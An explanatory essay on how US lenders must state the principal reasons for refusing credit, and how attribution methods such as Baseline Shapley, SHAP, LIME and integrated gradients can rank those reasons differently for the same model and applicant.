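# Ranking the main reasons for a model's decision when attribution methods disagree

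## What a lender must state, and how a scorecard supplies it

A lender in the United States that turns down a credit application must tell the applicant the principal reasons, meaning the few factors that mainly account for the decision. Legally, the refusal is an adverse action, a term that also covers closing an existing account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. For decades lenders took these reasons from a loan officer's notes or a table of points. Some lenders now score applicants with machine-learning models in which many variables interact, and nobody can read the reasons directly from such a model.

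Lenders get around this with attribution methods, which give each input a number for its share in the model's output. The lender ranks the inputs by these numbers and states the top ones as the reasons. However, several defensible methods exist, and they often rank the inputs differently for the same applicant and model. Researchers use the same family of methods to find which words of a prompt or which internal components account for a large language model's answer, and the methods disagree there too. Credit is the older and simpler case. The output is a single number, lenders have had a duty to explain it since 1976, and a person with something at stake reads the explanation.

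### From points to a refusal

A feature is an input variable of a model, such as credit utilization, the share of available credit that a borrower has already drawn. The traditional credit model is the scorecard, which computes a score from features with a sum simple enough to do by hand. To build one, an analyst divides each feature's range into bands, uses past loans to estimate how strongly each band is associated with default, and assigns more points to bands with lower risk. An applicant's score is the total of the points for her bands, and the lender refuses her if it is below the cutoff.

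The points are a rescaled form of log-odds. If p is the probability of default, the log-odds are L = ln(p / (1 − p)). The usual scorecard rests on logistic regression, which models L as a constant plus one term for each feature:

L = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The score is then S = A − B × L. The analyst chooses A and B for convenience, and B sets how many points correspond to a doubling of the odds. With B = 20 / ln 2, about 28.9, a score 20 points lower means twice the odds of default.

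An invented scorecard has three features: utilization, delinquency (the record of late payments) and length of credit history. An applicant receives 20 points for utilization, 30 for delinquency and 15 for history, a total of 65. The lender's cutoff is 120, where the odds of default are 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5%. The applicant is 55 points short, so the lender turns her down. Her odds of default are 2^(55/20), or about 6.7, times those at the cutoff, which makes her probability of default about 25%.

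Analysts work in log-odds because contributions add up in log-odds but not in probabilities. A gain of 25 points always divides the odds of default by about 2.4. It would cut the probability of default by about 13 percentage points for this applicant, who has 65 points, but by only about 5 for someone who has 100. A feature's contribution therefore depends on the applicant's other features when it is measured in probability, but not when it is measured in log-odds.

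Her 20 points for utilization count against her only if the reference has more. The reference is the applicant, group or input she is compared with. On a scorecard, the attribution for a feature is the reference's points minus the applicant's points. Once the lender has fixed the reference, it can rank the features by subtraction and has no further choice of method to make.

### What the notice must contain

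The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, publishes the regulation with numbered official comments on each provision. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A notice of refusal must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A letter that cites only the lender's internal policies, or only the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score, is not enough.

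Comments 9(b)(2)-1 to -5 in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* cover how the lender is to pick the reasons. The first sets no fixed number but says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The second requires the reasons to relate to and accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". Under the third, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. For example, it can state "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

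Comment 4 deals with credit scoring in particular. The lender may state only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This holds even where the applicant will not see the connection with creditworthiness; the comment's example is the age of a car. Comment 5 then declines to prescribe a method for selecting reasons and names two that will do:

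- Compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and state the factors on which she fell furthest below.
- Make the same comparison with the average for all applicants.

Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either one.

Checking whether the model scored a stated factor is easy, because it only requires looking at the model's inputs, but checking that the factor was a *principal* reason is much harder. The comments define "principal" only by these methods of selection, and they let the lender choose the method. So the ban on leaving out a principal reason rules out little until the lender has decided how to rank the reasons. Two lenders with identical models could send the same person different letters, and both could comply.

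Some refusals need no ranking. If a lender rejects everyone with a bankruptcy on file, comment 8 requires it to state the bankruptcy, regardless of how the rest of the application would have scored. If a loan officer decides after reading the file, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. Many lenders combine a score with human review, and the reasons must then come from the stage the applicant failed. If the score falls in a gray band between approval and refusal and a loan officer then refuses the applicant, the reasons must come from both stages, and the advice against giving more than four reasons applies to the combined list. An attribution computed on the model alone would describe only part of such a decision.

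A similar duty under the Fair Credit Reporting Act causes some confusion. A lender that used a credit score in taking adverse action must disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Key factors explain the credit score, while principal reasons explain the lender's decision, in which the score may be one of several considerations. Suppose a lender accepts an applicant's credit score but refuses her because her income is too low for the loan. The key factors might be utilization and late payments, but neither would be the reason for the refusal. Comment 9 states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons.

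### What the reasons are for

The Senate committee that reported the 1976 amendments explained why it wanted lenders to give reasons, and *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve System publication *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, reproduces the passage. The committee thought that creditors would avoid discriminating only if they knew they would have to explain their decisions. It also expected refused applicants to learn where their credit standing was weak, which it called a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit". The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) traces both purposes through later court decisions and draws a third from the same committee report, which is to let applicants correct mistaken or incomplete information that the lender acted on. Congress also hoped for some benefit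 to competition among lenders.

The three purposes do not obviously favor the same ranking. For deterrence, the lender must commit to an account of its decision that an examiner or a court could hold against it, so fidelity to the model matters most. Education favors factors the applicant can change. She can pay down a card balance within months, but a short credit history lengthens only with time. The committee cannot have had only quick remedies in mind, however, because its examples of useful reasons included short residence in an area. The correction of errors depends on whether the notice lists the factor that was based on wrong data. If a credit bureau has put a stranger's late payments on the applicant's file, she has a good chance of catching the mistake if the notice lists "delinquency", and a poor chance if delinquency ranks fifth and the lender lists only four reasons.

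Regulation B does not rank these purposes. In practice the lender sets the priority when it picks a method, probably without thinking of it that way.

### The law at the end of 2026

The CFPB's 2022 circular addressed lenders whose models are too complex for anyone to identify the reasons for a decision accurately. The CFPB concluded that these lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, that they may not use a model that prevents them from doing so, and that failing to understand their own model is no defense. In an endnote, the agency discussed post hoc explanations, which come from a separate procedure run after training and not from the model's own structure. The agency wrote that these explanations approximate the model and that a lender must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In a 2023 circular, the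 CFPB added that lenders may not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if the entries don't give the real principal reasons specifically and accurately.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among several dozen documents that the agency withdrew on May 12, 2025. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives general reasons: the agency would keep guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, it needed less guidance because it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on documents that were not binding. The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". It also says that much past guidance had gone beyond the statutes, but its examples concern other subjects, and it contains no argument against the reading of the law in the two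 circulars on credit notices.

The withdrawal therefore changed less than it may seem to. The circulars drew their conclusions from the Act, § 1002.9 and the official comments, all of which remain. A lender with an opaque model must still give specific reasons that accurately describe what the model scored. The warning against ticking the nearest box on the sample form also survives, because the 2022 circular quoted it from an appendix to Regulation B. Lenders no longer have an explicit federal statement that they must validate post hoc explanations, and the agency has said it will not prioritize enforcing withdrawn guidance. One can still derive a duty to validate from the word "accurately" in comment 2, but lenders now have more room to dispute how much checking that word requires.

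On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule amending Regulation B, but the rule leaves the requirements for adverse action notices in § 1002.9 unchanged. Its most disputed part removes the "effects test", under which a practice that was neutral on its face could be unlawful if it fell more heavily on a protected group and had no adequate business justification. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and tightens limits on special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. The summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* and the Government Accountability Office's review, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), both list these three subjects and do not list adverse action notices. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, confirms that § 1002.9 is unchanged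 and gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date.

The National Fair Housing Alliance asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the rule, and on October 29, 2026 two other organizations sued in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) announced the second suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent the plaintiffs. The Massachusetts suit concerns the three protections that the rule removed or narrowed, so the duty to give reasons should survive whichever side wins.

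The rule may nevertheless make the stated reasons matter more. Under the new official comment, which the NCLC reproduces, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to favor or disfavor people on that ground. A plaintiff who must prove intent will want to know which criteria led to the refusal, and the notice is often the only account of them an applicant gets. Meanwhile, comparing reasons for denial across lenders is becoming harder for small-business credit. According to the CFPB, a separate rule of May 1, 2026 dropped those reasons from the data that lenders must collect and report on such credit.

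European law provides a right to an explanation but has no equivalent of the short list of principal reasons. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that data protection law entitles such a person to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from November 20, 2026, lets consumers whose creditworthiness a lender has assessed by automated processing ask for human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds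 a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision based on a high-risk system, including credit scoring, but only where other EU law does not already provide one. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, a postponement would also make it uncertain when the article takes practical effect.

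Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data an AI system used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes, starting January 1, 2027, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes state rules that extend to the servicing and collection of loans.

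### One applicant, three leading reasons

The lender must still give the applicant with 65 points the reasons for its decision. Comment 5 describes two sets of averages that the lender can compare her points with. Another possible benchmark is the maximum number of points available on each feature, which shows where she lost the most. In the table, the number in brackets is the gap between the benchmark and her points.

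| Feature | Applicant | Average near the cutoff | Average of all applicants | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 20 | 45 (25) | 50 (30) | 60 (40) |
| Delinquency | 30 | 50 (20) | 70 (40) | 75 (45) |
| Length of history | 15 | 30 (15) | 30 (15) | 70 (55) |
| Total | 65 | 125 (60) | 150 (85) | 205 (140) |

The factor ranked first depends on what the applicant is compared with. It is utilization when the comparison is with applicants near the cutoff, delinquency when it is with all applicants, and length of history when it is with the maximum. The model is purely additive, and every figure is correct and calculated without approximation.

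The disagreement comes mainly from delinquency, where the average is 20 points higher in the whole pool than in the near-cutoff group. The average for utilization is only 5 points higher, and the average for history is the same. People who only just pass tend to have a few late payments themselves, so late payments do little to set the applicant apart from them. Her record stands out in the full pool because most applicants have nearly clean records, with an average of 70 points out of a possible 75. Both comparisons are reasonable, since the near-cutoff group shows what separated her from people who barely got the loan and the full pool shows how she differs from the ordinary applicant.

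The maximum is harder to defend as a benchmark. The average applicant earns 30 of the 70 points available for history, a shortfall of 40, compared with shortfalls of 10 for utilization and 5 for delinquency. History would therefore be the leading reason for the average applicant too, and for a large share of the applicants the lender rejects. A reason that nearly everybody receives reflects the design of the scorecard at least as much as it reflects the person. It could still be of some use to her, because with a cutoff of 120, history is the only feature on which full points alone would let her pass, although she would probably have to wait years to earn them.

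It is uncertain whether Regulation B allows the maximum. For this applicant, the maximum ranks the three features in the reverse of the near-cutoff order, which is difficult to call "substantially similar", and its leading reason also differs from that of the all-applicant order. For another applicant, it might agree with both. The comment doesn't specify how to measure similarity, or whether it must hold for each applicant or only across the lender's applicants as a whole. The two approved methods give different leading reasons for this applicant, and another method's results need to be substantially similar to those of only one of them.

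The lender could list all three features, since the notice has room for four reasons. The applicant would then receive the same letter whichever benchmark the lender had used, except for the order of the entries, and the comments do not require any particular order. Working scorecards usually have more features than the notice has room for, so the choice of benchmark determines which factors she hears about. She cannot tell this from the notice. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, and the comments do not require it to name the group with which it compared her.

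Correcting the leading reason also would not necessarily reverse the decision. If the applicant matched the near-cutoff average on utilization alone, she would have 90 points and the lender would refuse her again. To pass, she would need to match that average on all three features, for a total of 125. Regulation B does not require the lender to tell her this.

### When features act in combination

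All of this arithmetic depended on the scorecard giving the same points for a feature whatever the other features are. Machine-learning models can predict better partly because they drop that restriction and can represent interactions, which are effects that two or more features have only in combination. For example, high utilization may be a mild warning in someone who has always paid on time and a serious one in someone who has recently missed payments.

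Suppose the lender adds one interaction to the scorecard. Any applicant with both high utilization and recent late payments loses a further 20 points. The applicant has both, so her total drops from 65 to 45. The reference is a single borrower with the near-cutoff averages of 45, 50 and 30 points who does not incur the penalty. The gap between them is now 80 points: 25 for utilization, 20 for delinquency, 15 for history and 20 for utilization and delinquency jointly.

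An analyst might replace one feature at a time with the reference's value. Changing utilization alone gains 45 points, 25 from utilization itself and 20 from removing the penalty, which applies only when both conditions hold. Changing delinquency alone gains 40 points, 20 from delinquency itself and 20 from removing the same penalty. Changing history gains 15. These gains add up to 100 points, more than the total gap of 80, because this method counts the penalty twice.

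Changing the features one after another, and leaving each change in place, avoids the double counting but makes the attributions depend on the order. If utilization goes first, its attribution includes the 20-point penalty, and the attributions are 45 for utilization, 20 for delinquency and 15 for history. If delinquency goes before utilization, they are 40 for delinquency, 25 for utilization and 15 for history. The leading reason changes even though the model, the applicant and the reference are the same. Splitting the penalty equally gives 35 for utilization, 30 for delinquency and 15 for history, so utilization leads. An equal split is a sensible convention, but the model doesn't determine which of the two features is responsible for those 20 points.

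Comment 5 is less useful here than with an ordinary scorecard. Both of its methods start from the applicant's score on each factor and a group's average score on that factor, but a model with interactions has no such scores until someone decides how to divide the joint effects. If three in ten of the applicants near the cutoff incur the penalty, the group loses an average of 6 points that belong to neither utilization nor delinquency alone. Consumer Compliance Outlook alludes to this difficulty, noting that newer models may reach decisions through "complex interrelationships", which makes specific reasons harder to state. A lender with a nonlinear model that wants results "substantially similar" to those of the approved methods must first choose a rule for dividing the interactions, as well as a reference, and the regulation doesn't specify which rule to use.

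## Choosing an attribution method

Lenders have tried several rules for dividing joint effects among single features, and a model with four possible faults is enough to compare them. The faults are delinquency (d), many recent credit inquiries (q), a short credit history (h) and high utilization (u). Each has the value 1 for the applicant and 0 for the reference, and the applicant's log-odds of default exceed the reference's by

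3d + 2.5q + 4hu

The product hu is 1 only when h and u are both 1, so a short history and high utilization add 4 when they occur together and nothing when either occurs alone. The total gap is 9.5. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses these factors and effect sizes to question how lenders rank reasons. To keep the lists short, suppose the notice has room for two reasons.

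### Explaining a simpler model instead

In one early approach, analysts explained a model's decisions using a surrogate model, or proxy, which is a smaller, simpler model trained to reproduce the original's outputs. Some companies fitted a linear regression to the outputs of their machine-learning model, then drew reasons from the regression by familiar methods. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit research center developed with a working group of banks, states that proxies cannot accurately quantify the importance of individual variables in the original model, and that lenders should not use them for adverse action notices.

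Suppose half of the four-factor model's applicants have a short history, half have high utilization, and the two are unrelated. The linear proxy that best fits 4hu across these applicants is 2h + 2u − 1. If an applicant has a short history and low utilization, the model adds nothing to her log-odds for the short history, because the penalty applies only when both faults are present. The proxy still gives her short history a weight of 2, so her notice could name a factor that made no difference to her score. The proxy makes this mistake for the half of applicants who have exactly one of the two faults, even if it predicts scores fairly well on average.

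LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, reduces the problem by fitting a new surrogate for each applicant. It works in four steps:

1. Generate many artificial applicants by altering the real applicant's values.
2. Score each of them with the original model.
3. Give more weight to those who resemble the real applicant.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted scores, and treat its slopes as the importance of the features.

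LIME fits a linear function g by minimizing the sum of w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the artificial applicants z, where f is the original model and the weight w(z) shrinks with distance from the real applicant. Whoever runs LIME has to choose how fast the weight shrinks, and FinRegLab warns that the results are sensitive to this choice.

In the example, the choice determines which two reasons the notice lists. Suppose the artificial applicants are the 16 possible mixtures of the applicant's values and the reference's, and each replaced value multiplies a mixture's weight by r. The slopes are then 3 for delinquency, 2.5 for inquiries, and 4/(1 + r) each for short history and high utilization. With r = 1, every mixture counts equally, short history and high utilization get 2 each, and the notice lists delinquency and inquiries. With r = 1/4, short history and high utilization get 3.2 each, and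 the notice lists them instead.

LIME also describes the model only near the applicant. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at Wells Fargo, points out that a notice compares a refused applicant with an approved one, and the two are usually far apart. A linear model fitted around one of them may be badly wrong for the other. According to FinRegLab, LIME is used less than it once was, and it is now sometimes a benchmark for other tools.

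### Replacing one factor at a time

Single replacement, the one-at-a-time method from the scorecard example, needs no surrogate. For a model f and an applicant x, the attribution to feature i is

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by the reference's value)

For n features, this takes n + 1 runs of the model. On an additive model, the result is exact and matches the subtraction a lender would do on a scorecard. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper from a company that sells credit models and explanations for them, calls the technique "drop one" and says it is common for logistic regression.

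For the four-factor applicant, single replacement gives 3 for delinquency, 2.5 for inquiries, and 4 each for short history and high utilization, so the notice lists short history and high utilization. As on the scorecard, the method counts the joint penalty twice, so the four values add up to 13.5 when the gap is 9.5.

Single replacement can also make the opposite error. If the model instead applies the penalty of 4 when either fault is present, the joint term becomes 4(h + u − hu). The applicant has both faults, so replacing only one changes nothing because the other still triggers the penalty. Single replacement therefore gives both factors 0, although the penalty accounts for 4 of the 9.5. Shanklin and colleagues raise this case against treating single replacement as the answer. The single-replacement scores now add up to 5.5. Comparing their sum with the gap is a quick check for interactions,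 but it can miss them because the effects of faults that compound and faults that substitute for each other can cancel out.

Single replacement does respond to interactions, although it doesn't divide them among the features. Zest AI therefore goes too far in arguing that the method cannot account for interactions and that nothing supports its use on machine-learning models. Whether failing to divide interactions is a defect depends on what the number is for. If the credit bureau has misreported the applicant's utilization, correcting the entry will lower her log-odds in the original model by exactly 4, so a method that reports 2 understates the error's effect.

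### Averaging over every order

The most common way to divide joint effects comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing what players earn together. Each player's share is the average amount they add when players join one at a time, taken over every possible order. To apply this to a model, an analyst treats the features as players and the score as their joint earnings.

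A player can be absent from a game, but a model needs some value for every input. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, proposed Baseline Shapley, in which an absent feature has its value in a chosen reference. If v(S) is the model's output when the features in group S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference's, the attribution to feature i is

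φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and the factorials give the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Four features can be switched to the applicant's values in 24 possible orders. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5 in every order. Short history adds 4 in the 12 orders where high utilization has already been switched and 0 in the other 12, so it averages 2. High utilization also averages 2. Baseline Shapley therefore gives 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, which add up to 9.5, and the notice lists delinquency and inquiries. The notice from single replacement lists neither, even though both calculations are exact and use the same model, applicant and reference.

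The methods are still closely related. Single replacement measures what a feature adds when it switches last, with all the others already at the applicant's values. With n features, each comes last in 1/n of the possible orders, so Baseline Shapley gives the effect of single replacement a weight of 1/n, or one quarter when there are four features.

Nair and colleagues adapted Baseline Shapley for adverse action notices, and Shanklin and colleagues report that Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure. The lender picks a reference that the model would approve, takes the difference in log-odds between the refused applicant and that reference, divides it among the predictors, and reports those with the largest shares. Nair and colleagues start with two factors, where each factor's attribution averages the effect of switching it when the other factor has the applicant's value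 and when it has the reference's. With three factors, there are four such effects to combine, weighted 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

Their illustration uses 50,000 simulated credit-card customers, ten predictors, and a neural network constrained so that, for example, more late payments could never lower the predicted risk. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. One applicant has a probability of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference, a gap of about 3.24 in log-odds. The age of her oldest credit account contributes 1.93 of this gap (about 60%), and inquiries in the past year contribute 1.01 (31%). For a second applicant, with a probability of 85.8%, overdue accounts and amounts make up most of the gap.

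This shows that the procedure runs and gives sensible output, but hardly tests how it divides interactions. In the paper, only two pairs of predictors interacted noticeably, one pair measuring utilization and the other debt. Those four predictors contributed very little for the first applicant, so single replacement would probably have produced much the same list for her.

Baseline Shapley becomes impractical with many predictors because it needs the model's score for every mixture of the applicant's and the reference's values, which is 2ⁿ scores for n predictors. Nair and colleagues consider it practical up to about 20 predictors, or roughly a million scores, and advise combining related predictors when there are more.

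The lender must also decide which model output to divide among the factors. Nair and colleagues prefer log-odds because models tend to be simpler on that scale, but the applicant receives a yes or a no. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important feature can depend on whether one explains the probability, the log-odds or the decision. The choice also changes the ranking in the example. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose log-odds exceed the reference's by more than 2.8, with refusal coded as 1 and approval as 0. Baseline Shapley then gives 2/3 to delinquency, 1/6 each to short history and high utilization, and nothing to inquiries, which ranked second on the log-odds scale. Inquiries get nothing because adding them never turns an approval into a refusal. Explaining the decision seems closer to the purpose of a notice, but it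 discards a lot of information. For example, all four factors get 1/4 if the threshold is 3.5.

### Versions for tree ensembles and neural networks

Credit models often have hundreds of features, so lenders rely on shortcuts that exploit the structure of a particular type of model. FinRegLab reports that lenders fairly consistently use tree-based SHAP for tree ensembles, especially those built with XGBoost, and integrated gradients for neural networks.

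A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions to sort applicants into final groups, or leaves, and each leaf carries a number. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is a family of methods and a popular software library. Lenders often use its interventional version with XGBoost. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) explains that this version replaces absent features with values drawn from data. In effect, it computes Baseline Shapley against many reference applicants and averages the results. Other versions fill in the absent features differently, so choosing a version also means choosing a comparison group.

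Because the model is built from trees, the program doesn't have to try every mixture. Suppose a mixture of one refused applicant and one reference applicant reaches a certain leaf of a tree only if it has the applicant's values on *a* features and the reference's values on *b* others. If the leaf has value V, each of the *a* features receives V × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!, and each of the *b* features loses V × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!. The program adds these amounts over all leaves and trees. In the four-factor model, the joint penalty is in a leaf that requires the applicant's values on both history and utilization. Here a = 2, b = 0 and V = 4, so each factor receives 4 × 1/2 = 2, as before.

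Nair and colleagues have a more basic objection to tree models. A tree model's score jumps at the boundaries between leaves, so two nearly identical applicants can receive different predictions. Nair and colleagues think nobody could explain such a rule to the applicant who was refused. But their objection would also rule out the traditional scorecard, whose scores jump between bands. Even with a smooth score, any cutoff separates nearly identical applicants.

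Integrated gradients suit models whose output changes smoothly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method for neural networks. Imagine the reference turning gradually into the applicant, with every feature moving at the same relative pace. At each point on the way, the model's gradient shows how fast the output is rising with each feature. Adding up the rises that belong to feature i gives its attribution:

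IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

Here x is the applicant, x′ is the reference, and α is the fraction of the path covered. A program approximates the integral with a sum over points along the path.

For the term 4hu, the gradient with respect to h is 4u. Utilization, u, equals α along the path, so h's attribution from this term is the integral of 4α from 0 to 1, which is 2. By symmetry, u also gets 2 from this term. Integrated gradients give 3, 2.5, 2 and 2 overall, the same as Baseline Shapley.

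The two methods give different results if the joint effect is curved. Let h and u take any value between 0 and 1, and replace 4hu with 5.4hu², so that the penalty rises slowly at moderate utilization and steeply near the top. The gap is now 10.9. Baseline Shapley uses only mixtures in which each feature has either the applicant's value or the reference's. Since u² equals u when u is 0 or 1, it splits the 5.4 evenly between h and u, giving each 2.7, and delinquency leads with 3. Integrated gradients use the points in between. The gradient for h is 5.4α², which integrates to 1.8, and the gradient for u is 10.8α², which integrates to 3.6, so high utilization is now the leading reason.

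| Joint term | Method | Delinquency | Inquiries | Short history | High utilization | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4hu (both faults needed) | Baseline Shapley | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| | Integrated gradients | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| | Single replacement | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 13.5 | 9.5 |
| 5.4hu² (curved) | Baseline Shapley | 3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| | Integrated gradients | 3 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
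| | Single replacement | 3 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 16.3 | 10.9 |
| 4(h + u − hu) (either is enough) | Baseline Shapley | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| | Integrated gradients | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| | Single replacement | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 9.5 |

Because attribution methods are usually matched to model types, two lenders whose models score everybody almost identically can still get different leading reasons if one uses boosted trees and the other a neural network. This matching is largely for computational reasons. Integrated gradients require a gradient, which a tree ensemble doesn't have, while Baseline Shapley works on any model but can require a lot of computation. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) extends the gradient approach to ensembles that mix trees with neural networks, and claims that its method is the only one that assigns credit correctly in such cases.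 That is true only if correctness is defined as adding up changes along a path, because Baseline Shapley needs only the model's scores and so also works on mixed ensembles.

### What the axioms settle

Supporters of Shapley values often defend them by listing properties that any fair attribution should have, known as axioms. The usual four are:

- **Efficiency**, or completeness: the attributions add up to the whole gap. Single replacement fails this in all three cases in the table.
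- **Dummy**: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- **Symmetry**: two features with interchangeable roles in the model, and with the same values, get the same attribution.
- **Linearity**, or additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, a feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in those two.

Linearity matters in practice because a boosted-tree model is a sum of trees, so a program can explain each tree separately and add up the results. The axioms also rule out some abuses, such as a lender giving weight to an input that the model ignores or leaving part of the gap unexplained.

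Shapley proved that only one division satisfies all four when each player is either in the game or out of it. Vendors and researchers sometimes cite this as proof that Shapley values are the correct explanation of a model. But utilization can be 35% or 80%, and Sundararajan and Najmi point out that once features can take intermediate values, infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms. Singling one out takes further axioms. Both Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients meet the requirement that a change of units, such as from dollars to thousands of dollars, must not alter the attributions. What separates them is one more condition:

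- *Demand monotonicity* leads to Baseline Shapley. If the output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature must not lower its attribution.
- *Proportionality* leads to integrated gradients. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the feature values.

Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate proportionality with a model that cubes the sum of two features. When the features are 5 and 1, the output is 216. Integrated gradients splits this into 180 for the first feature and 36 for the second, the same 5 to 1 ratio as their values. Baseline Shapley splits it into 170 and 46.

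Monotonicity seems more important for lending. Suppose a model adds a penalty equal to the smaller of two risk measures, one for delinquency and one for utilization, and the reference has zero on both. An applicant with 0.9 for delinquency and 1 for utilization incurs a penalty of 0.9. Integrated gradients assign all of it to delinquency, which is the smaller measure along the whole path. If her delinquency worsens to 1.1, the penalty rises to 1, but integrated gradients assign all of it to utilization, so the attribution to delinquency falls from 0.9 to zero. Baseline Shapley raises the attribution to delinquency from 0.45 to 0.5.

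*Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) compares the two methods on monotonic models, with credit scoring as an example, and argues that a good attribution method should preserve a model's monotonicity. Baseline Shapley does this for monotonicity in individual features. *Explaining Risks* (2025), a paper on financial models, also chooses Baseline Shapley because it keeps more of the desirable axioms than other Shapley variants do. The monotonicity argument is fair for a lender that has constrained its model to be monotonic. It is weaker if the model treats both very low and very high credit use as risky, because the model is then not monotonic in that feature.

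Some claims of uniqueness for attribution methods are wrong or narrower than they sound. The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP argued that the symmetry axiom was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi refuted this with a model that multiplies three features, each equal to 1. A method that always switches the features in the same order gives all the credit to the third and still satisfies the remaining conditions. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness, but its conditions include a restricted form of symmetry, and the proof depends on first fixing a rule for what counts as an absent feature. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) notes that integrated gradients uses the only single path that treats the features symmetrically, but that a mixture of paths can also do so. Baseline Shapley is such a mixture.

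### Is a fair division a measure of importance?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make the broadest criticism of Shapley values in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They accept the mathematics but argue that a theorem about dividing a total fairly does not establish that a feature's share is its importance.

One objection to Shapley values concerns the linearity axiom. Game theorists have called it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms, because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. Without it, the remaining axioms don't determine a unique result. Another objection is that when a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, Shapley values give every feature an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If two such features are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5.

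Both points have decent replies. Sundararajan and Najmi defend linearity by arguing that an attribution summarizes the model linearly anyway, so it should keep any linear structure the model already has. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds that the axiom is useful where several models vote, since a feature's attribution is then the weighted sum of its attributions in each. Many credit models are sums of trees, so linearity has a clear meaning for them even if a sum of two games may mean little in general. Other methods also give the two features equal credit. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients give 0.5 each, and single replacement gives 1 each because the product is zero when either feature is zero. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that many of their criticisms extend to other methods.

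Their remaining argument is harder to answer. Shapley values average a feature's effect over many comparisons, including ones nobody has asked about, so the average may not match the effect of any change a person could make. In the four-factor model, short history has a Shapley value of 2, but replacing it changes the log-odds by 4 if utilization is high and by 0 otherwise.

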